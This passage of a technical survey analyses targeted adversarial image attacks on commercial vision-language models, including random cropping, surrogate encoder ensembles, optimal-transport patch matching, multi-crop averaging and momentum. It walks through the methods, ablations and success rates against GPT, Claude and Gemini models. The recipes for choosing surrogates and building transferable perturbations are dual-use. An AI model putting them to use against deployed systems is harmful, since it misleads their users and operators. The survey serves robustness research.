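Li and colleagues had measured at most 2% for AttackVLM on each of these victim models. If the higher figures are right, cropping and the ensemble together improve on whole-image matching with the best single encoder by only 17 points on GPT-4o and three points on Claude 3.5.

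The higher figures are open to some doubt. In the same paper's test of 100 images on GPT-4o, AttackVLM matches even one keyword on at most 9% of images. That is hard to reconcile with descriptions that fit the target's general theme for 70% of images, and it is much closer to the results of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' comparison within M-Attack is better evidence for cropping because only the matching changed.

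### Random crops favour the centre

M-Attack places its crops without regard to what the picture shows, but it does not treat all parts of the picture equally. Take square crops with sides s times as long as the image's, where s is at least one half, and let every position be equally likely. The left edge of the crop then lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − s, measured as a share of the image's width. A point at distance d from the nearest side of the picture falls within the crop's width with probability

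min(1, d / (1 − s)).

The same formula holds for the height, and the probability that the crop contains the point is the product of the two.

For a crop of 64%, s is 0.8 and 1 − s is 0.2. Every crop contains the centre, where d = 0.5 in both directions, and all other points at least 20% in from all four sides, which together make up 36% of the picture. A point 10% in from two adjacent sides has a one-half probability of falling within the crop's range in each direction, so it is inside the crop a quarter of the time. Over 300 steps, the centre receives 300 updates and this point receives about 75.

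M-Attack varies the size of its crops, which weakens the effect. The last column of the table assumes square crops, with every area from 50% to 100% equally likely.

| Position of the point | Crops of 64% | Crops of 50–100% |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 100% | 100% |
| 10% in from one side, halfway along it | 50% | 73% |
| 10% in from two adjacent sides | 25% | 60% |
| 2% in from two adjacent sides | 1% | 15% |

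When the crop size is fixed at 64%, a pixel very close to a corner receives about three updates in 300 steps, so it can hardly change. When the size varies, the pixel receives about 45 updates, more than the 16 it needs to reach its limit if they all have the same sign. M-Attack can therefore still change the corners, but they get far fewer updates than the centre.

Random cropping updates the centre of an image most often and the corners least, which suits photographs with the main subject in the middle. If a picture shows a kite in one corner and empty sky in the centre, the sky gets the most updates and the kite the fewest. Kwak and colleagues confirm that attacks on local regions do much better than earlier attacks, but they criticise M-Attack for choosing those regions at random over the whole image, because it often updates areas with little influence on the model's answer.

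Li and colleagues say that M-Attack concentrates its changes on crucial regions. Crop placement can do this only when the crucial region is central. Any further concentration has to come from the gradients, whose signs may be more consistent from step to step in some parts of the image than in others.

Random cropping causes a related problem in some methods for training encoders, which teach the encoder to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same picture. Peng (2022), in *Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning*, found that such crops are often too alike to teach the encoder much. Peng proposed using the image's content to decide where to crop and making central positions less likely.

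### FOA-Attack: matching the patches as well

FOA-Attack (Jia et al., 2025) keeps M-Attack's random crops, but it compares the embeddings of separate patches as well as the whole-image embeddings that M-Attack uses. The patch embeddings preserve more about the parts of the scene. CLIP ViT-B/16 produces 196 of them for a 224-pixel image.

Many patches are nearly redundant, such as those that show the same stretch of sky. FOA-Attack therefore uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each image's patches into a few groups with similar lists of numbers. It represents each group by its average, or centre, and starts with three groups per image.

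The attack then has to decide which source centre should move towards which target centre. It treats this as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move goods from a set of suppliers to a set of customers. The cost C_ab of pairing source centre a with target centre b is one minus their similarity. A plan π gives the share π_ab of a that goes to b, and the attack looks for the plan that solves

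minimise Σ C_ab · π_ab, where all shares of each a, and all shares of each b, add up to 1.

Suppose the target shows a dog on grass, and the source and target each have two centres. The first source centre has a cost of 0.3 to the dog and 0.8 to the grass, and the second has 0.4 and 0.7. If each source centre went to its nearest target centre, both would go to the dog, and nothing in the altered image would come to resemble grass. The constraint prevents this, so the plan sends the first to the dog and the second to the grass, which has a total cost of 1.0, compared with 1.2 for the opposite pairing. FOA-Attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly finds an approximation of the lowest-cost plan that spreads each source centre slightly across the target centres.

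The complete loss for one surrogate, which the attack minimises, is

L = 1 − cos(whole source crop, whole target crop) + 0.2 · Σ C_ab · π_ab.

FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack. On the 1,000 image pairs, it beat M-Attack at every threshold on all three victim models.

| Victim | Attack | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
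| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 86.8% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | FOA-Attack | 94.8% | 75.1% | 57.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | 75.5% | 44.8% | 26.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | FOA-Attack | 86.7% | 53.4% | 41.5% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | M-Attack | 17.9% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | FOA-Attack | 28.4% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 0.7% |

The threshold affects the score more than the choice of attack does. On GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers M-Attack's score by 48 points, while switching to FOA-Attack raises the score by 6 to 19 points.

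Some of FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack comes from a second attempt. If the attack with three groups fails, it runs again with five. In a test on 100 images against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73% and took 90 minutes. FOA-Attack reached 76% in 113 minutes with only the first attempt, and 81% in 217 minutes with both. Five of the eight percentage points came from the second attempt, which M-Attack did not have. A second run of M-Attack would use different random crops and would presumably succeed on some of the images that failed the first time.

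Removing the patch comparison from FOA-Attack lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 81% to 76%, and removing the whole-image comparison lowered it to 78%. With 100 images, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack, which was 15 points on GPT-4o at the 0.5 threshold, was smaller in later comparisons. It ranged from −1 to 5 points on the ten VLMs that Kwak and colleagues tested, and averaged 5 points on the six commercial models that Jia and colleagues (2026) tested.

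The constraint that makes FOA-Attack cover the whole target also forces it to match every source centre to something in the target, even if the centre represents a background that resembles nothing there. Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that such forced pairings push the image towards accidental similarities that exist only in the surrogate. Their newer attack measures how well each source centre matches its best counterpart and gives poorly matched centres less weight.

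They tested this on three commercial VLMs with 100 image pairs each, using ten groups per image and giving the patches ten times as much weight as FOA-Attack does. Without any patch comparison, the mean ASR was 70.3%. The strict constraint raised it to 82.3%, and adjusting the constraint to the quality of each match raised it to 86.0%. Loosening the constraint equally for all centres gave 82.0%, no better than leaving it strict.

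## Combining surrogate encoders

Random crops keep an attack from depending on how the image lines up with one patch grid, but the attack still depends on the surrogate's weights because every crop passes through the same encoder. For example, CLIP ViT-B/16 might respond to a faint texture as though it were fur, wherever the texture appears and at several sizes. Averaging over crops would not remove that texture from the attack, even though it may have no effect on a victim model with different weights. Many attacks on commercial VLMs therefore use several encoders at once, called a surrogate ensemble.

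### Averaging over encoders

With m encoders f₁ to f_m, the attack looks for the δ that solves

maximise E[ (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(t(x + δ)), fⱼ(x_target) ) ], with the same limit ε on δ.

E is again the average over the random crops t, and the sum runs over the encoders. The attack averages similarities rather than embeddings because the same position in two encoders' embeddings has no shared meaning. All the similarities depend on the same pixels, so the attack can compute one gradient per encoder and average the gradients.

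A simple model shows why the two averages do different work. Write the gradient from encoder j and crop t as

g = c + eⱼ + vⱼₜ.

Here c is common to all encoders, eⱼ is specific to encoder j but the same for all its crops, and vⱼₜ changes with every crop. Averaging over crops removes vⱼₜ but leaves c + eⱼ, however many crops the attack uses. Averaging over encoders also shrinks eⱼ. If three encoders have unrelated eⱼ terms of equal size, the average of those terms is 1/√3, or 58%, as large as each one. The reduction is smaller for related encoders, such as M-Attack's three versions of CLIP.

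When gradients are averaged across encoders, an encoder with large gradients can dominate the others. If three encoders give a pixel the gradients +3, −1 and −1, the average is positive and the pixel value rises, although lowering it would increase two of the three similarities. Each encoder also needs its own forward and backward pass, so three encoders of equal size triple the compute.

### Removing encoders from M-Attack

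When Li and colleagues (2025) removed the ensemble from M-Attack, its ASR and keyword matches fell by about 40%. They also removed one encoder at a time. The table gives the ASR on 100 image pairs, with a step size of 1 for every victim.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without CLIP ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
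| Without CLIP ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing ViT-g/14 from the ensemble halves the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.0. If ViT-B/32 is removed instead, the attack works about as well on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but almost never succeeds on Claude 3.5. An ensemble is therefore useful partly because an attacker may not know which encoder matters for the victim model.

A more varied ensemble does not always transfer better. Li and colleagues also tried replacing one of the CLIP encoders with BLIP-2, an open VLM with a different architecture. Attack success rose on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but fell on Claude 3.5.

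### Small patches and large patches

Li and colleagues attribute the ensemble's benefit to differences in patch size. A 224-pixel image contains 256 patches of width 14, 196 of width 16, and 49 of width 32. In their pictures of the pixel changes, amplified fivefold, encoders with 14- or 16-pixel patches produce finer detail, while the encoder with 32-pixel patches better preserves overall shapes. This is only a visual impression. The removal test can't isolate the effect of patch size, because ViT-g/14 is also much larger than the other two encoders and its training data came from LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web.

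Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from single surrogates on ten encoders and 1,000 images, and conclude that transfer between different patch sizes is the hardest. However, their averages for patch size 14 include BLIP-2 and three versions of DINOv2, which also differ from CLIP in training. The next table gives the average similarity to the target for only the six CLIP encoders, two of each patch size.

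| Image built on | Tested on patch size 14 | Tested on patch size 16 | Tested on patch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size 14 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Patch size 16 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Patch size 32 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The figures are best compared within a column, since some encoders give higher similarities than others for any image. In the last column, images built on small-patch encoders score about 0.2 lower than images built on the other patch-32 encoder. In the first two columns, images built on patch-32 encoders do about as well as the rest. Transfer between CLIP encoders is therefore difficult mainly from small patches to large ones. This may be because a 32-pixel patch blends fine patterns together, whereas a coarse pattern still spans several small patches.

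### The best surrogates depend on the victim

Zhao and colleagues next ran M-Attack-V2 with pairs of surrogates that share a patch size. The table gives the ASR.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIPs, patch size 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two CLIPs, patch size 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIPs, patch size 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| DINOv2 base and small, patch size 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |

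Of the four pairs, the patch-32 pair is the best on Claude 3.7 and the worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Switching to the patch-14 CLIPs lowers the rate from 70% to 6% on Claude 3.7 but raises it from 59% to 92% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The comparison between patch sizes 32 and 16 is the cleanest, because each pair consists of OpenAI's base-size CLIP and a base-size CLIP trained on LAION. The pairs differ mainly in patch size, and their results differ by 54 points on Claude 3.7 and by 32 points in the opposite direction on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together with the removal test on Claude 3.5, this is good evidence that patch size itself matters. It is unclear why Claude models of that period were so sensitive to it. Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that Claude responds more to consistent overall structure, and GPT-4o and Gemini more to detail. Large patches in Claude's own encoder would also fit the results, but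 Anthropic has not published its design.

Images built on two DINOv2 encoders fooled GPT-4o 91% of the time, which is surprising because images built on CLIP transfer poorly to DINOv2.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for a set of four encoders that would work on all three victims. They dropped the large DINOv2 and BLIP-2, which had transferred poorly, kept the two patch-32 CLIPs, and tried six ways of adding two encoders with smaller patches. The six mixtures reached 97–99% on GPT-4o, 59–73% on Claude 3.7 and 90–97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the smaller-patch encoders to the patch-32 pair raised the score by at least 31 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no clear difference on Claude 3.7.

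The chosen set adds OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and a very large patch-14 CLIP trained on LAION. It reached 99%, 67% and 97%. Another mixture did better on Claude 3.7, with 73% compared with 67%, but the chosen set scored highest on the strictest keyword test. GPT-4o's descriptions matched every keyword for 40% of its images, compared with 19–28% for the other five mixtures.

This procedure used the victims' answers to choose the surrogates, so the results on these three VLMs are better than an attacker could expect on a victim they have never tested. The paper's results on GPT-6 Astra and other newer VLMs don't have this problem, since the selection relied on older ones.

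### Looking for broad peaks

Earlier work focused more on how to combine surrogates than on which ones to use. CWA, the common weakness attack of 2024, is the best-known example. It is based on the idea that an attack can end on a narrow peak, where the average similarity is high for one exact δ but drops if δ changes slightly. A victim's peaks are unlikely to match the surrogates' exactly, so a broad peak should transfer better than a narrow one.

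CWA therefore uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from model training. Write S(δ) for the average similarity over the surrogates. The attack then looks for the δ that solves

maximise min S(δ + r), where the minimum is over all small changes r.

To approximate this, each step first moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers S fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original δ. Each step takes more compute because it needs an extra gradient.

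SSA-CWA, which researchers tried on Bard, combines this with random changes to the image's frequencies. It does poorly at targeted attacks. Li and colleagues (2025) measured an ASR of 9% on GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured 11% on GPT-6 Astra and 17% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack, which averages its surrogates with equal weights, reached 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. SSA-CWA also took 546 seconds per image, about 25 times as long as M-Attack.

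M-Attack shows that an attack can succeed without a sophisticated way of combining surrogates. This does not show that searching for broad peaks is useless, because SSA-CWA, which does search for them, also lacks M-Attack's random crops and uses different surrogates. A fair test would add this search to M-Attack and change nothing else.

### Adding encoders with different training

M-Attack's surrogates are all CLIPs, so they may share peculiarities that come from matching images with captions. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present MPCAttack, which keeps M-Attack's three CLIPs and adds two encoders that were trained differently. These are the base version of DINOv2 and the image encoder of InternVL3-1B, a VLM with about a billion parameters.

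InternVL3-1B also generates a description of the source image and one of the target image. CLIP's text encoder embeds each description, and MPCAttack combines the result with CLIP's embedding of the corresponding image, weighting the image 0.6 and the text 0.4. The attack then scales the embeddings from CLIP, InternVL and DINOv2 to length one and joins them into one vector. It adjusts the altered image to bring its vector closer to the target's and further from the source's.

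Li and colleagues (2026) present the joined list as a way to make the encoders work together, in contrast to earlier attacks that treat each encoder separately. But for lists made of three parts of length one,

cos(joined lists) = (1/3) · (cos for CLIP + cos for InternVL + cos for DINOv2).

Joining the lists is therefore plain averaging, with equal weight for each family of encoders. The substantive differences from M-Attack are the new surrogates, the use of text, the push away from the source image, and the use of momentum.

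On four commercial VLMs, with 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5, MPCAttack had a mean attack success rate of 63.4%, compared with 44.5% for M-Attack and 47.7% for FOA-Attack. Removing CLIP lowered success more than removing either of the other two encoder families. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, a newer encoder also trained on image-text pairs, lowered success as well. Using a larger InternVL model raised it, and using a newer version of DINO made little difference.

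### Better surrogates or better methods?

MPCAttack changes both the surrogates and the method, so its lead over M-Attack could come from either or both. To separate the two, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the older attacks the same surrogates and tested them on four open VLMs. M-Attack's mean ASR rose from 44.1% to 51.6%, while MPCAttack reached 63.3%, so the surrogates account for about 8 of the 19 points between them. FOA-Attack rose from 48.6% to 58.1%, closing about two thirds of its gap to MPCAttack.

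Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, repeated the comparison with M-Attack-V2 included. The table shows their results averaged over six open VLMs, with 1,000 image pairs each.

| Attack | With its own surrogates | With MPCAttack's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 60.4% | 72.5% |
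| M-Attack-V2 | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| MPCAttack | 79.9% | 79.9% |

MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack halves when both use the same surrogates, and most of its lead over M-Attack-V2 disappears. The method still matters, since M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack by more than 10 points with the same surrogates. Wang and colleagues' own PRAF-Attack, which also compares the encoders' intermediate layers, reached 87.7% with these surrogates.

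Some of the gain from new surrogates may come from using a surrogate in the same model family as the victim. With MPCAttack's surrogates, M-Attack gained 23 points on InternVL3-78B, a larger version of the surrogate InternVL3-1B, but only 7 to 12 points on each of the other five VLMs. Sharing a family doesn't fully explain the gains, because the smallest was on InternVL3.5-14B, which is also in that family.

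Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on commercial VLMs, with 100 image pairs and a threshold of 0.3. The table shows the ASR on the three GPT-6 models. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every combination reached an ASR of at least 95%.

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | Its own five | 48% | 38% | 49% |
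| M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Its own four CLIPs | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Its own four CLIPs, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | 73% | 75% | 83% |

Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to the four CLIP models raised results by 7 to 14 points. With identical surrogates, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points, whereas Wang and colleagues found the two almost level on open VLMs. The two papers use different victims, image pairs and thresholds, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

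Surrogates also account for part of M-Attack-V2's lead over the original M-Attack, which uses one fewer CLIP. Zhao and colleagues removed the two main changes, averaging over several crops and adding extra target images, but kept the four CLIPs and a form of momentum. This version reached 49% on GPT-6 Astra and 32% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 40% and 24% for M-Attack. Restoring the two changes raised the rates to 68% and 58%. By this estimate, the new surrogates and momentum together add 8 to 9 points, and the changes to crops and targets add 19 to 26 points.

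The estimate is rough because two tests of the same attack gave different results. In the paper's main comparison, the complete M-Attack-V2 reached 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna, which differ by 8 and 18 points from its results in the other test. The gain credited to surrogates and momentum is about as large as that difference on Astra and smaller on Luna.

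## Why one random crop gives a noisy direction

Adding encoders shrinks the part of the gradient that is specific to one encoder. Another part changes with every random crop, and M-Attack draws only one crop per step. Gradient variance is how much the direction changes from one random transformation to the next. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found it to be very large in M-Attack and designed M-Attack-V2 to reduce it.

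### How little two crops agree

They first compared the gradients of successive attack steps. The cosine similarity between them was almost zero in M-Attack and about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2. They then held the attack at a single step and drew pairs of random crops, so that changes to the image between steps could not affect the result. They measured each pair's overlap as the area the two crops shared divided by the total area they covered. Gradient similarity fell steeply as the overlap shrank, and was below 0.1 for overlaps under 80%.

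Two crops of equal size reach 80% overlap by this measure only if they share 89% of their area. Randomly placed square crops that each cover 64% of the image overlap by about 73% on average, and only about three pairs in ten exceed 80%. Most successive crops of this kind would therefore give almost unrelated directions, even though a person would see nearly the same picture in both.

M-Attack can succeed despite these noisy directions because it takes many steps. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a small part that all crops share and a large random part. Over 300 steps, the shared part grows by a factor of 300, while the random parts mostly cancel and grow only by a factor of about 17, the square root of 300. The shared part can eventually outgrow the random part, but many individual steps move a pixel the wrong way and later steps have to undo them.

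### The patch grid and the moving target

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that vision transformers divide their input into a fixed grid of patches, so the patch borders fall in different places on the image with every crop. Because the encoder's attention layers combine information from all patches, changing what each patch contains changes the gradient across the whole image. The gradient pattern of ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, stayed much the same in their tests as long as the crops overlapped heavily.

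The gradients also have a few very large entries, which Zhao and colleagues describe as spikes. If a list of 100 numbers contains one 30 and the rest are 1, moving the 30 to a different position produces a list whose cosine similarity to the original is only 0.16. A small shift in the position of the spikes can therefore make two gradients look almost unrelated.

Yet all 100 numbers are positive in both lists, so an attack that uses only the signs, as M-Attack does, would make the same update from either list. The similarity of M-Attack's raw gradients may therefore exaggerate how much its steps disagree, and the similarity of the signs would be a more direct measure.

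The second reason is that M-Attack can also crop the target image. If the target shows a dog beside a car, the crop at one step may contain mostly the dog and the crop at the next step mostly the car. The two steps then pull the source image towards different embeddings, even if the source crop is the same.

The moving target is probably the less important cause, since cropping the target made little difference in the ablations of Li and colleagues (2025).

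### Averaging several crops

M-Attack-V2 deals with the first cause by averaging over K random crops per step, usually ten. Zhao and colleagues call this Multi-Crop Alignment.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the same kind of averaging to attack classifiers that randomly transform their input as a defence. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) adds that lower variance makes such an attack converge faster. The underlying mathematical result assumes a smooth, convex objective, which neural networks do not have, but the attack based on it left even a finely tuned defence with almost no robustness.

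In both works the victim is the randomised classifier itself, so the attacker wants faster progress on it. In a transfer attack, faster progress on the surrogate could just mean faster overfitting to it.

To see what averaging does, let gₖ be the gradient from crop k and μ the average gradient over all possible crops. The residual rₖ = gₖ − μ is the noise in crop k, and σ² is its average squared length. When the attack averages K gradients, the noise in the result is the average of K residuals. Its squared length contains K terms in which a residual meets itself and K(K − 1) terms in which two different residuals meet:

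variance = (1/K²) · [ K·σ² + K(K − 1)·ρ̄σ² ] = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρ̄σ².

Here ρ̄ is the average of rₖ·rₗ over pairs of different crops, divided by σ². Zhao and colleagues define ρ̄ using the angle between residuals and state the result as an upper bound. With the definition used here, the result is an equality.

The first term shrinks as K grows, while the second approaches ρ̄σ². If ρ̄ is 0.05, for example, ten crops reduce the variance to 14.5% of its original value and a hundred crops to 6%, but it stays above 5% however many crops are used.

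ρ̄ measures the similarity between the residuals left after subtracting μ from each gradient, not between the gradients themselves. The second term therefore represents noise shared by all the crops in one step rather than useful agreement, and averaging more crops can't remove it.

If the attack draws its crops independently from a fixed image, ρ̄ is zero and the variance is exactly σ²/K. Zhao and colleagues say that ρ̄ is nonzero because all the crops come from the same image, but this does not follow, because the shared image makes the gradients similar through μ, which the residuals no longer contain.

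The published algorithm randomly transforms the targets again for every crop, which avoids shared noise. If the attack compared all ten crops with one randomly transformed target, any peculiarity of that target would push all ten gradients the same way.

### From one crop to ten

The same model predicts how similar two successive steps should be. Their noise is unrelated, so only μ contributes to the agreement between them, and the similarity is approximately

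‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²/K).

Suppose ‖μ‖² is 0.025 times σ². The similarity is then 0.025/1.025, or about 0.02, with one crop and 0.025/0.125, or 0.2, with ten. These are close to the values that Zhao and colleagues measured for the two attacks. The ratio of 0.025 is only an illustration, chosen to give 0.2 for ten crops, but it is encouraging that it also gives almost zero for one. M-Attack-V2 also steadies the target, which may explain some of the measured increase.

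The next table shows the effect this would have on a single pixel in an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, if μ and the noise are spread evenly over the pixels and the noise is Gaussian. Net progress is the number of steps in the right direction minus the number in the wrong one.

| Crops per step | Similarity of successive steps | Steps in the right direction | Net progress in 100 steps | Gradients per encoder in 100 steps |
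|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 56% | 13 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 69% | 38 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 94% | 89 | 10,000 |

With one crop, 44 of every 100 steps go the wrong way and cancel 44 of the others. Averaging ten crops triples the progress per step but needs ten times as many gradients. In this model, an attacker makes the most progress for a given amount of compute by using one crop and taking more steps. Averaging helps when the number of steps is limited, or when a graphics card can process the crops at the same time.

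In the experiments, ten crops sped up convergence, and a hundred sped it up only slightly more. Transfer was best with 10 to 20 crops and declined with more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some noise helps by acting as regularisation, which keeps the attack from fitting the surrogates too closely.

The decline is plausible because averaging over crops makes the attack follow μ more closely, including the parts of μ that work only on the surrogates. *Season* (2026) similarly argues that the surrogate's own bias still dominates the result when earlier methods steady the gradient, for example by averaging over a small neighbourhood of the image.

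### Steadier targets

M-Attack-V2 deals with the moving target in two ways. It replaces M-Attack's strong target crops with mild changes, which keep at least 90% of the image, rotate it by up to 15 degrees and flip it half of the time. It also adds P auxiliary targets, usually two. These are pictures from COCO, a public collection of photographs, whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. The loss that the attack minimises for each crop is

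loss to the target + (λ/P) · Σ loss to each auxiliary picture.

With λ = 0.3 and P = 2, each auxiliary picture has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the target. If the target is a brown dog on a lawn, the auxiliary pictures might show other dogs on grass. They should pull the source image towards what these pictures have in common rather than the details of one photograph. A larger λ adds variety but can make the description less faithful to the target.

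Zhao and colleagues support this part, Auxiliary Target Alignment, with a theorem about drift. Drift is the average distance between the embedding that the attack aims at and the embedding of the unaltered target. Let D be the average pixel change that M-Attack's strong crops cause, d the smaller change from mild transformations, and q the average embedding distance between an auxiliary picture and the target. Let L be the most by which the encoder can magnify a distance between images. Then

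drift of a strongly cropped target ≤ L·D

drift of a mildly changed auxiliary picture ≤ L·d + q.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it compares only upper bounds. Suppose the bound is L·D = 5 for the cropped target and L·d + q = 1.1 for the auxiliary picture. Embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the first bound rules nothing out. The cropped target could still drift less than the auxiliary picture, say by 0.4 rather than 0.6. And the second bound is smaller only if q is less than L·(D − d).

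Picking the closest pictures in a collection doesn't ensure that q is small either, because the collection may contain nothing much like the target. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating q as 2(1 − cosine similarity), but this formula gives the square of the distance. For a similarity of 0.8, it gives 0.4, while the distance is 0.63.

The theorem also doesn't justify using auxiliary pictures. A mildly changed version of the target drifts by at most L·d, which is less than the bound of L·d + q for an auxiliary picture. If low drift were the only aim, the attack should use only the mild changes. The better argument for auxiliary pictures is that mild changes barely move the embedding and so add little information, while similar pictures add variety without straying far. Experiments are needed to show whether this variety improves transfer.

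*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) keeps random views of the target but compares the source with m of them at every step, which divides the variance they cause by m. The method optimizes a single perturbation to work on any source image, so it must also handle changing source images.

### Momentum as a memory of earlier crops

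The third part of M-Attack-V2 is momentum. At each step, the attack updates a running average m of its gradients g:

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g.

Each gradient enters the momentum term with a weight of 0.1, which then shrinks by a tenth at each step. Crops often miss the corners of the image, and momentum keeps changing a corner's pixels for some steps after the last crop that contained them. Zhao and colleagues therefore call this Patch Momentum, although it uses the standard momentum formula.

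Momentum also reduces noise. If the underlying direction changes slowly, this running average removes as much independent noise as a plain average of 19 gradients. It needs no extra passes through the encoders, so it combines many crops with much less computation than processing them all in the same step. However, the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image and may be out of date.

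M-Attack-V2 combines momentum with the Adam optimiser, which divides each entry of the momentum m by the typical recent size of that entry's gradient. A pixel whose gradient is always large therefore moves no further than one whose gradient is always small. Unlike taking signs, this moves a pixel less if its gradient keeps changing direction.

### What the ablations support

Zhao and colleagues removed the components from M-Attack-V2 while keeping its surrogates, and tested each version on 100 images. In the table, "keywords" is the share of images for which the victim's description matched at least half of the target's keywords.

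| Removed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, keywords | Claude 3.7, ASR | Claude 3.7, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 72% | 67% | 32% |
| Averaging over crops | 92% | 70% | 66% | 35% |
| Auxiliary targets | 93% | 68% | 62% | 22% |
| Both | 93% | 62% | 62% | 31% |
| Momentum | 96% | 71% | 66% | 32% |

They conclude that averaging over crops and auxiliary targets contribute most of the improvement and that momentum also helps. The table supports this only weakly. Removing the averaging led to five fewer successful images on Gemini 2.5 Pro and one fewer on Claude 3.7, while sampling alone gives a standard error of about five points for a rate near 67%. The keyword results for Claude 3.7 are also odd, because removing the auxiliary targets lowered the score by ten points, but removing the averaging as well raised it by nine.

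Gemini 2.5 Pro may be too easy to attack for this test. The full attack succeeds against it on 97% of images, so a version with a somewhat worse direction can still succeed on most of them.

Momentum and averaging over crops may also each reduce the noise when the other is removed. Momentum still combines crops from many steps without the averaging, and each step still uses ten crops without momentum. Removing either one could therefore have little effect, even if removing both would weaken the attack a lot. None of these versions lacks both, so the table doesn't show how much noise reduction matters overall.

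A comparison of update rules on the same victim models suggests that the optimiser accounts for more of the improvement. The first row is the original M-Attack, and the other rows are M-Attack-V2 with different ways of turning the gradient into a step.

| Attack | Update | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Signs | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Signs | 98% | 90% | 46% |
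| M-Attack-V2 | Signs, with momentum | 96% | 87% | 57% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Adam | 99% | 97% | 67% |

Ten crops, auxiliary targets and better surrogates together raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.7 by only nine points when both attacks used sign updates. Switching from sign updates to Adam added another 21. Momentum accounts for about half of those 21 points, but adding it to sign updates slightly lowered the success rate on the other two victim models.

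This seems to contradict the previous table, in which removing momentum lowered the result on Claude 3.7 by only one point. The drop was probably small because the version without momentum kept Adam's rescaling, which Zhao and colleagues describe as essential. If so, spikes in the gradient are at least as much of a problem as disagreement between crops, and an attack can reduce the effect of the spikes without drawing more crops.

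### Fewer steps, more passes

The results for different step sizes are better evidence that M-Attack wastes steps. Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.25 lowered its ASR from 95% to 71% on GPT-4o, from 83% to 55% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 37% to 16% on Claude 3.7. If every step went the same way, 300 steps of 0.25 could still move a pixel by 75, almost five times the limit of 16, so the smaller step size should have done little harm if the steps rarely cancelled.

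This fits the simple model above, in which a pixel makes about 13 steps of net progress in every 100. Over 300 steps of size 0.25, it would move by only 9 or 10. M-Attack-V2 lost much less from the same reduction, going from 98% to 96% on GPT-4o, from 98% to 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 67% to 52% on Claude 3.7. Part of this advantage may come from Adam.

M-Attack-V2 comes close to its best results within 300 steps, while M-Attack needs about 200 more. M-Attack does notably worse at 100 and 200 steps than at 300, whereas M-Attack-V2's attack success rate hardly changes.

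The two kinds of step differ greatly in size. We count one source pass each time a crop of the source image goes forward and backward through one encoder.

| Attack | Steps | Crops per step | Encoders | Source passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 300 | 1 | 3 | 900 |
| M-Attack | 500 | 1 | 3 | 1,500 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 4,000 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 300 | 10 | 4 | 12,000 |

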